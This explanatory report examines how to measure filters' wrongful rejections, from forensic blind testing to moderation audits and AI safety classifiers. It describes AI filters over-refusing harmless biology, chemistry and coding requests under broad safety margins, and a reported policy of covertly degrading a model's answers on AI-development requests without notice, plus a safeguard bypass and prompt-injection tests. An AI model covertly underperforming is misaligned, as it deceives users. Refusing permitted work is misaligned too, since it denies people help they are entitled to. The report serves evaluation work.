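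The largest gap was at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas. The laboratory's results for samples with this target ranged from 0.073 to 0.078, all below the limit. They were acceptable measurements, but a filter that rejected cases at 0.08 or above would have accepted them all.

The firearms results raise a different problem. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, cover 51 mock cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which examiners mostly had to decide whether the same gun had fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 determinations, or 40.3%. In 29 of the 558, the right answer was that the item was unfit for comparison. Among the 529 comparisons with a definite true answer, the inconclusive share was 42.5%:

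| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The examiners answered "different guns," which could help clear a suspect, in only about a quarter of the comparisons where it was true. The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as satisfactory because forcing examiners to choose when the marks are poor could cause errors. It also made many of the cases difficult on purpose, so these rates probably don't apply to its ordinary work. A single case could include dozens of comparisons, which makes the percentages less certain than they look.

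A filter that sends doubtful cases to manual review can produce the same pattern. If it rejects no known-good probes but diverts three-quarters of them, its wrongful-rejection rate is zero, but it still delays most of the customers those probes represent. Its operator should report accepted, rejected and diverted probes separately.

### What carries over to automated filters

A test of the chemistry alone would have missed Houston's two procedural failures, which occurred in paperwork and data extraction. This supports sending at least some probes through the whole service. The NRC's heavier testing at the start of a contract would also suit a company that has just changed its filter or vendor.

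The Department of Transportation's reasons for stopping are much harder to apply to a filter, because a worker who falsely tests positive has a strong reason to complain and a way to prove the mistake, while most people a filter wrongly rejects have neither.

Blind specimens were an addition to many other checks on the laboratories. The health department inspects the laboratories twice a year and sends them test samples every quarter. Its 2023 guidelines require at least 10% of the samples in each batch of initial drug tests to be calibration or control samples. One control must contain the drug at 75% of the cutoff, which makes it a known-good case near the boundary, and another must look to the analysts like a real donor's specimen. For many filters, known-good probes would be the main check rather than an additional one.

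Laboratory methods also change slowly. A laboratory must validate a new test before using it and check every new batch of chemicals. The health department proposed testing for the four additional opioids in May 2015, but transport testing for them did not begin until January 2018. A filter vendor can replace its model overnight without telling customers, and years of clean results with the old model are then weak evidence about the new one. This is the most important difference for an operator to consider when setting rules for ending a programme.

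Every employer in the transport programme reported false positives to the same office, a practice worth copying. An employer with 2,500 tests a year sent 25 blind specimens, about 19 of them negative. If its laboratory had started reporting drugs in 5% of clean specimens, the employer would have had a 62% chance of noticing within a year. A hundred such employers using the same laboratory would together have seen a false positive about every four days. Companies that rent the same filter could likewise pool their probe results.

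## What does the evidence from content moderation show?

Outside researchers can test a moderation filter without the operator's help, because anyone with an account can post a harmless message and see whether it appears. Platforms mostly publish results from rechecking a sample of the content they removed. The two approaches give very different numbers, partly because they measure different things.

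This kind of testing predates social media. Around 2000, American schools and libraries began installing web filters to keep pornography away from children. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) tested seven of these filters on health sites and pornographic sites in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked an average of 1.4% of the health sites and 87% of the pornographic ones. At the most restrictive settings, they blocked 24% and 91%. The strictest settings blocked 17 times as many health sites, but only four percentage points more of the pornographic ones. In Britain, the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group later ran a public tool that checked which sites internet providers' filters blocked, and it found charities among them.

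### The Twitch audit

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested how well AutoMod, the chat filter on the live video platform Twitch, handles hate speech. AutoMod holds back messages that it flags as unsuitable, and the streamer or a moderator can then allow or refuse them. The researchers had considered 43 large platforms, looking for one with an adjustable machine-learning filter and a place to test it where no stranger would have to read the messages. Twitch had such a filter, and an untagged stream there is in effect private.

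The researchers used three automated accounts, or bots:

1. A messenger bot posted labelled messages in the private stream's chat, slowly enough to respect Twitch's limit of 20 messages in 30 seconds.
2. A receiver bot watched the chat as a viewer would and recorded every message that appeared.
3. A third bot collected Twitch's notices about the messages AutoMod held, which included the offending words and a category such as misogyny.

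The researchers sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, most of them drawn from more than 107,000 comments in four datasets. For the main test, they turned on all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters (disability; misogyny; sexuality and gender; race and religion) at "Maximum Filtering", the strictest setting.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
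|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social-media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages that people wrote to fool hate-speech filters | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written messages, the hateful ones mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real tweets, the hateful ones mostly indirect | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod did no better than chance, since it stopped hateful and harmless messages equally often.

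The last column depends heavily on how the researchers decided what was harmless. In SBIC, they counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. Posts that only some annotators found offensive therefore count as harmless, and AutoMod may have been right to hold some of the 9%. In ToxiGen, they kept a harmless message only if another AI model had also rated it as clearly harmless. This probably removed the difficult cases, so the 2% understates how often AutoMod wrongly holds harmless messages.

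A smaller test looked at sensitive words in harmless sentences. Twitch's guidelines allow certain words that might otherwise break its rules if the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering or affectionate way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that contained no slurs and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write ten positive, educational or neutral sentences with each. One result was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting, "Some Filtering", and 98.5% at the strictest. (The paper's abstract mentions only the lower figure.)

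These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary chat, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity. The sentences also share 20 phrases, so they provide far less evidence than 200 independent tests would. Some of the answers counted as correct are debatable too. In one sentence, a group of women proudly call themselves "strong independent bitches", and a streamer who chooses the strictest setting may well want to see that message before the audience does. But few streamers would likely want to hold back the sentence about living freely.

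On the Implicit Hate Corpus, moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised the share of hateful messages caught only from 6.31% to 6.42%. The test of harmless sentences used different text, so the two results aren't exactly comparable, but they resemble the pattern Richardson and colleagues found in web filters.

The likely explanation is that AutoMod relies on particular words. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that had got through and contained no slurs, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked contained swearing. When the researchers disguised 50 sensitive phrases by replacing some letters with asterisks, the share blocked fell from 100% to 4%.

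AutoMod also seems to evaluate each message on its own. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent one after another, and the same 35 when the researchers alternated them with harmless ones. Changing the order of the messages made no difference either. This makes AutoMod easier to probe than a filter that takes the conversation into account, because a message should get the same result in an empty stream as in a busy one.

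### Missing messages and banned accounts

Some messages appeared neither in the chat nor among those AutoMod had held, which the researchers noticed only after their first experiments. They sent some of the missing messages by hand and found that Twitch stopped them before they were posted. They then kept a full log and compared it with the list of messages they had sent, which let them identify all the missing ones.

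Twitch's documentation didn't mention this third destination. Most of the missing messages contained specific slurs, so the researchers suspect that a platform-wide list of banned words acts before AutoMod does. By the paper's measure, the disappearance rate was 54.8% for hateful messages about sexuality and gender, but only 1.5% for misogynistic ones.

An operator can avoid this blind spot by accounting for every probe. If it sends 1,000 messages, of which 900 appear and 60 are on hold, it should find out what happened to the other 40. Re-reviewing AutoMod's decisions would never find them, because AutoMod didn't make a decision about them.

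Twitch also kept banning the bots, although they stayed within its message limit. The researchers attribute the bans to Twitch's fraud defences, and had to create about 30 developer accounts using temporary and personal phone numbers. The bans make the results less certain, because outsiders can't be sure that a platform treats a suspicious account the same way as an ordinary viewer's. A platform testing its own filter could exempt its test accounts from bans, as long as their messages still went through the filter.

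### Filters that companies rent

Many websites rent a moderation filter instead of building one. The website sends a text to the vendor's service, which returns scores for categories such as hate or harassment, and the website decides what score is high enough to block the text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five of these services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used two of the datasets from the Twitch audit, along with Civil Comments, which contains longer comments, and HateXplain, which contains short and explicit ones. The services wrongly flagged these shares of the harmless texts:

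| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The best service depends on the kind of text. Perspective made the fewest wrongful flags on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, but on SBIC it made more than twice as many as OpenAI's service. A company choosing a vendor would learn more from testing the services on a few hundred harmless posts from its own site than from any of these benchmark results.

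A low rate of wrongful flags can also mislead if the filter isn't tested on known-bad cases too. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service had the opposite problem on Civil Comments, where it missed only 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

Results for some groups were much worse than the averages. ToxiGen's texts about Jewish people included 200 hateful and 200 harmless ones, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Even if it caught every hateful text, it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. To test whether naming a group was itself the cause, the researchers wrote neutral sentences and changed only the group's name. They concluded that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They also found, as the Twitch audit did, that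 the filters have trouble with harmless speech that uses words common in hate speech, such as replies to hateful posts and reclaimed slurs.

Part of the problem is the threshold rather than the model. On ToxiGen, Perspective would score a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Yet decisions based on those scores were right only 61.6% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. Until they do, customers need to test the service with their own threshold, because the vendor's accuracy figures may be based on a different one.

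The researchers ran most of the tests twice, a few months apart, with consistent results. But the figures are more than two years old, and vendors may have replaced the models since.

### What Meta publishes about its own mistakes

Meta rechecks samples of the content it has acted against on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Reviewers judge whether each item broke the company's rules. Sometimes two people review an item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta uses the share that broke the rules as an estimate of precision and calculates a 95% confidence interval for it. The samples cover several languages and most kinds of enforcement.

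Meta first published the results in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

About one removal in eleven or twelve is therefore a mistake, and Meta removes so much that these mistakes number in the millions. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across the two.

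Meta says the mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of the "hundreds of billions" of items people posted in the quarter. If the total was 200 billion, the rate was about one in 3,800. At that rate, an outsider would need to send Meta more than 11,000 random ordinary posts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, whereas Meta's reviewers would expect to find about nine mistakes in any 100 removals.

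This is consistent with the much higher rates in the two audits. The audits used text about the groups that hate speech targets, while Meta's total includes ordinary posts such as holiday photographs and birthday greetings. A platform could wrongly remove one post in 3,800 overall and still remove a large share of the posts in which people quote abuse they have received. Meta's published averages can't show whether this happens on its platforms.

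### The bug of late 2025

In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta says its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent. It doesn't say how long the period lasted, what kind of posts were affected or how it discovered the bug.

A fault like this can be easy to miss in a quarterly average. If it lasted one day and doubled the previous quarter's daily number of mistakes, it would have caused about 570,000 additional wrongful removals but lowered the quarter's precision by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Sending known-good posts every hour could have revealed the bug on the day it began, if some of them resembled the posts it affected.

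Re-review works better than probes when nobody knows what to look for, because Meta's sample of real removals includes slang, jokes and news events that no author of probes would have thought of. But the filter has already removed the posts by the time a reviewer sees them, and small groups seldom appear in the sample. Probes can cover those groups deliberately and test a new model before it removes anything.

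Some errors may fall outside Meta's measurement. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes several restrictions in the autumn of 2026 that Meta blamed on errors in its systems. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed an unusual burst of activity by the account. A day later, he said the company's network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts, and Meta again cited technical errors.

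In the No Kings case, the system reacted to how the account behaved, so a reviewer who rechecked individual posts might find nothing wrong with any of them. Testing for this kind of error would require testing the whole service, for example with a test account that behaves like a campaign on its busiest day. These cases became news because of who was affected, so they don't show how often such errors happen. An ordinary user's account might have stayed suspended for much longer.

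### The move to language models

Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with large language models. By June 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites, the models handled about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The 13% figure combines wrongful removals with missed violations, so wrongful removals could have become more common even as total errors fell.

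In the Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues gave seven openly available language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod. But the published scores imply that they also wrongly flagged about 19% to 37% of the harmless ones, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. Those models are much weaker than the best ones available now, and the researchers did not tune them. Even so, a filter that interprets context better can still reject more harmless messages if it also flags messages more readily, which is a reason to check it for wrongful rejections.

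Seeding known-good posts would be a natural way for a platform to compare the old reviewers with the new ones. Meta's description of how it measures precision mentions only the relabelling of removed content, but Meta and other platforms may still seed posts without disclosing it. An October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Wallace also cites, found that platforms have disclosed little about how they test their automated systems.

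### Error rates under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission. For example, TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 show that its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions, according to the trade news site Global Dating Insights.

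The second figure is a form of precision, so it doesn't show what share of harmless videos TikTok removes. It is also hard to compare with Meta's 91%, because TikTok's figure covers only automated decisions while Meta's includes those of human reviewers, and the two companies may choose and check their samples differently. TikTok's filter could also look more precise simply because more of what people upload to TikTok plainly breaks its rules.

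The quality of the reports is also a problem. The Commission introduced a common format, which first applied to the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of the eight largest platforms in the EU and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness across all eight. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million inhabitants.

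Platforms must also send the Commission's public database a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent about 630 million in those six months. The statements don't contain the posts or allow anyone to trace them, so outsiders can't use the database to recheck the decisions. Earlier studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports, but labelled the decisions as not fully automated in the database. If a platform's reports disagree about which decisions were automated, its error rate for automated decisions is also doubtful.

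According to Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. This is not the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to contest a decision they believe is wrong. If most of the reversals were justified, though, the figures suggest a minimum number of mistakes.

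DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* suggests using appeals to check whether a sudden rise in removals comes from over-blocking. If a filter starts removing more innocent posts, there should be more appeals, or at least more successful ones. In the case it examines, Meta's enforcement rose but the total number of appeals stayed level. A rise in successful appeals would be a useful warning, but a level total is weak reassurance, since many people whose posts are removed never appeal.

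Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in the period the Commission covered, or about one for every 90,000 decisions that users contested with the platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But it decided some of these cases in the user's favour only because the platform hadn't sent it the content. It also hears complaints about harmful posts that a platform left online, so some of its reversals concern wrongful acceptances. An estimate of wrongful rejections would have to exclude both kinds of case, and it would still be based on the very few people who persisted that far.

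## What happens when harmless prompts are sent to the safety filters of AI models?

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually screen requests. Like a platform's moderation, this screening can block harmless text, and outsiders can test it in much the same way. In 2026, outside tests and Anthropic's own disclosures documented the filter around its model Claude Fable 5 unusually well.

### How a safety classifier works

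Developers can train a language model to decline requests itself. A *safety classifier*, or guardrail, is a separate filter. In the simplest arrangement, it reads the prompt before the model does and either passes it on unchanged or returns a fixed refusal without sending the prompt to the model.

Some classifiers also watch the answer as the model writes it. In *PGuard* (2026), the research group Alibaba AAIG describes one that works like this:

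1. As the model reads the prompt and writes its answer, the classifier copies numbers from several of the model's internal layers.
2. It converts them into a probability for each category of risk.
3. It flags the text if any probability reaches the threshold for its category.
4. The operator's software then reports the text, interrupts the answer or steers it. It can also ask a slower, more careful filter for a second opinion.

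Anthropic's cybersecurity filter also has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Fable 5.1. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. Blocking depends on the two verdicts together.

A second stage can remove many wrongful rejections. If the detector flags 5% of harmless requests and the second stage upholds one in ten of those flags, the filter blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. Long tasks are more likely to run into a wrongful block, because an AI agent may send dozens of requests to finish one job. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a job with 40 requests has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block.

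### Claude Fable 5 from June to December

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A few vetted organisations got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic feared the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Fable's classifiers therefore diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. They did the same with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one.

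Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. It had most biology and chemistry requests "fall back" to Opus, and warned that the filters would catch some harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the filter had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics.

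For one kind of request, help with developing frontier language models, Anthropic's safeguards deliberately made Fable's answers worse without notifying the user. The company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly.

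Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so that these requests also fell back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had originally made the safeguard invisible because users can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It added that an invisible safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

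Customers couldn't check the claim about false positives, which weakens this reasoning. A known-good probe that tested only whether an answer arrived would have passed. The tester would have had to judge the quality of the answers and, with 0.03% of traffic affected, would have needed about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including even one affected case.

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine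 coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter by rewriting the classifier's rules to detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the question, fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable could then answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

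The 85% figure gives a rough upper limit on the first filter's precision. If Anthropic tested the old and new filters on the same requests, and the new filter was right about everything it let through, then at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks were mistakes by the August standard, so the old filter's precision was at most 15%.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic said its cyber safeguards wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests, according to the software blog *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). The rate of wrongful blocks can't be determined from this figure alone, since a fall from 10% to 4% and a fall from 1% to 0.4% are both 60% reductions. The new filter also allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic's system card says it was still more likely to trigger than the filter on its less capable model, Claude Opus 5.

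Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded the programmes that give vetted organisations access to Mythos.

As of December, Fable models still divert requests to another model if they involve offensive cybersecurity, a large share of professional biology or a narrow set of AI development tasks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are refused, with no fallback to another model. Users doing routine cybersecurity work can expect many diversions, and Anthropic charges for some kinds of refused request. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memory, so something the user never typed can trigger a block. A test that sends only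 a typed question won't find these errors.

### An outside probe with 120 exam questions

The clearest outside test of Fable's filter appears on an individual's web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. In June 2026, its author took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the right answer. The questions came from eight subjects in three bands:

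| Band | Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No plausible risk | High-school mathematics | 0 |
| | Philosophy | 0 |
| | Econometrics | 0 |
| Ordinary science close to the filter's targets | High-school biology | 15 |
| | College chemistry | 9 |
| | College medicine | 8 |
| Subjects the filter was expected to flag | Virology | 11 |
| | Computer security | 0 |

The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. One asked about natural selection in giraffes, and another about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine after hard exercise. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 when tested with the same software, which rules out a fault in the prompts or the software. Each block produced a distinctive error message, so nobody had to judge whether an answer counted as a refusal.

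The groups are small, so the true block rates are uncertain. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions in the first band, but the 95% upper limit on the block rate for such questions is about 6%. For the 15 computer security questions, the limit is about 18%. The claim that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology is also uncertain. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, all four of the questions that got through would be about virology roughly one time in 20.

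The author warns that the results are a snapshot, since Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time. In June, Fable was available only from the 9th to the 12th, and Anthropic has changed both the cyber and biology filters since then. The test also used the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and few people ask AI models questions in that format.

The overall figure of 36% depends mostly on the author's choice of subjects. Half of the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine. Other evaluators got very different rates around the time of launch, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch:

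| Measured by | Requests | Refused or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| The outside probe | 120 exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All of these figures could be right. A filter that triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions overall can still make a model nearly useless to a biologist. Vals AI's cybersecurity result seems to conflict with the probe, where the filter let through all 15 computer security questions. The probe's author suggests that the filter may react to code and practical tasks rather than textbook knowledge, which would explain the difference.

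Having another model answer refused prompts also makes a filter's errors harder to see in a product's results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but 56% when refusals counted as failures.

### When a harmless request is blocked on purpose

All 43 blocks in the outside probe were in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. Under that policy, perhaps none of the blocks was a malfunction, and the 17 questions in those subjects that got through are the odder result. But all 43 blocked questions were harmless by any ordinary standard, so the wrongful-rejection rate could be 36% or zero, depending on whether blocks that follow the policy count as wrongful.

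Anthropic calls the disputed area a *safety margin*. It deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In August, the company described harmless requests caught by the margin as false positives. Its September system card defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which leaves out harmless requests that the margin is meant to block. That explains how Fable 5.1 could have both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives, as the card says.

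An operator can avoid this confusion by recording whether each probe is harmless and whether the current policy allows it. The share of all harmless probes that the filter blocks measures how much the policy burdens users, while the share of allowed probes that it blocks measures how often the filter malfunctions. The operator needs to record both answers before the test, because otherwise it could excuse any embarrassing block as part of the policy's safety margin.

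The August update changed the second answer for many of the 120 questions. Anthropic now says Fable should help people learn biology, so the 15 school questions should get through by both standards. The author published the questions and the test scripts, so anyone can rerun the tests.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the margin. Useful and dangerous biology can look the same, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and people who want a weapon can disguise their work as ordinary research. A single missed case could be catastrophic. The margin also protects against minor *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a filter), because a request that gets only slightly past the filter's boundary is probably still harmless. Finally, Anthropic argues that without a crude filter, it would have had to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it built a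 better filter.

The last argument is persuasive for a short period, and the August update suggests that most of the biology margin was temporary. The argument about jailbreaks is less convincing. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still responded with a stricter classifier that interrupted more ordinary programming. If every bypass into the margin leads to a wider filter, the margin doesn't protect harmless users from the consequences of minor jailbreaks.

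Some critics think Anthropic set the filter too strictly even for its own purposes. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that Goldman quotes. Others object to who the restrictions harm. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that they would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

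A third objection, made by paddo, is that a diverted request isn't necessarily a safe one. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the hardest coding test, the filter sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. All the successful attacks were in that model's answers, and none were in the 2,826 answers from Fable itself. This shows that diversion has its own risks, although it isn't a fair comparison of the two models because the filter sent the most suspicious requests to the weaker one. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks also behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

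The margin doesn't explain every error. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so any difference between their scores should come from the filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proof, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, although none of the tasks concerned cybersecurity, according to paddo. Blocks on such tasks were mistakes by either definition. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance might account for part of the gap, and Anthropic said the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards.

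### Sets of harmless prompts

Researchers have built collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous, to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench is much larger and includes a subset of especially difficult prompts.

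The choice of prompts changes the result greatly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two freely available text filters, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on 100 harmful prompts, 100 difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 100 more ordinary ones. Their published figures imply these results for prompts sent as text:

| Filter | Harmful, blocked of 100 | Difficult harmless, blocked of 100 | Ordinary harmless, blocked of 100 |
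|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

Each filter blocked the difficult prompts at least six times as often as the ordinary ones, so the rate of 78% is a poor measure of how many customers WildGuard would turn away. Even the ordinary prompts come from a test collection, so they may not resemble the requests a particular company receives.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, takes its harmless cases from WildChat, a set of real conversations with AI models, using only prompts that WildChat's creators had labelled safe. Three AI models then labelled each prompt again, and the majority decided. The full *TRACE* set has 1,993 prompts, 43% of them safe.

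Wu and colleagues compare 18 filters by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, but a high score does not guarantee few wrongful rejections. A filter that blocked every prompt in TRACE would catch all the harmful ones with a precision of 57%, for an F1 score of about 73%. Llama Guard 3 also scored 73%, but judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, it probably missed many harmful prompts and blocked few harmless ones. Anyone choosing a filter therefore also needs its wrongful-rejection rate.

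Developers can also test filters on their own traffic. To see whether Fable 5.1 interfered less with defensive security work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related requests to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. People whom Fable kept blocking may have stopped bringing it such work, so sampling requests to other models is a sensible way to avoid one-sided feedback. The main weakness is that if the AI grader classifies the same harmless sessions as suspicious as the filter does, it will leave out those the filter is most likely to block.

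It also matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable's extra filters, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so a test of the model alone would have missed most of what Fable's users complained about. Zhang and colleagues attribute a refusal to the filter if they find an exact match for its fixed refusal message, and to the model otherwise. An operator can do this with answers it has already stored.

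### A perfect score on images

Zhang and colleagues also sent the prompts as pictures of text, with only the typed instruction "Answer the question shown in the image." Neither filter blocked any of the 200 harmless prompts in this form.

When the test sent the prompts as pictures, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the 200 harmless prompts and none of the 100 harmful ones. Both filters can read only text, and the test software removed the picture before calling them, so they received the same harmless sentence all 300 times. When the test sent the harmful prompts as text, WildGuard blocked all of them and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. The harmless prompts alone would have made the filters look excellent, because by the rule of three, no rejections in 200 prompts puts the wrongful-rejection rate below about 1.5%.

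The filter's verdict didn't depend on the picture at all, so no threshold would have helped. An operator who tested only the harmful prompts and saw the filter miss all 100 might have concluded that it was bad at recognising harmful pictures, and lowered the threshold. GuardReasoner-VL, a filter built to read images as well as text, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful prompts in either form.

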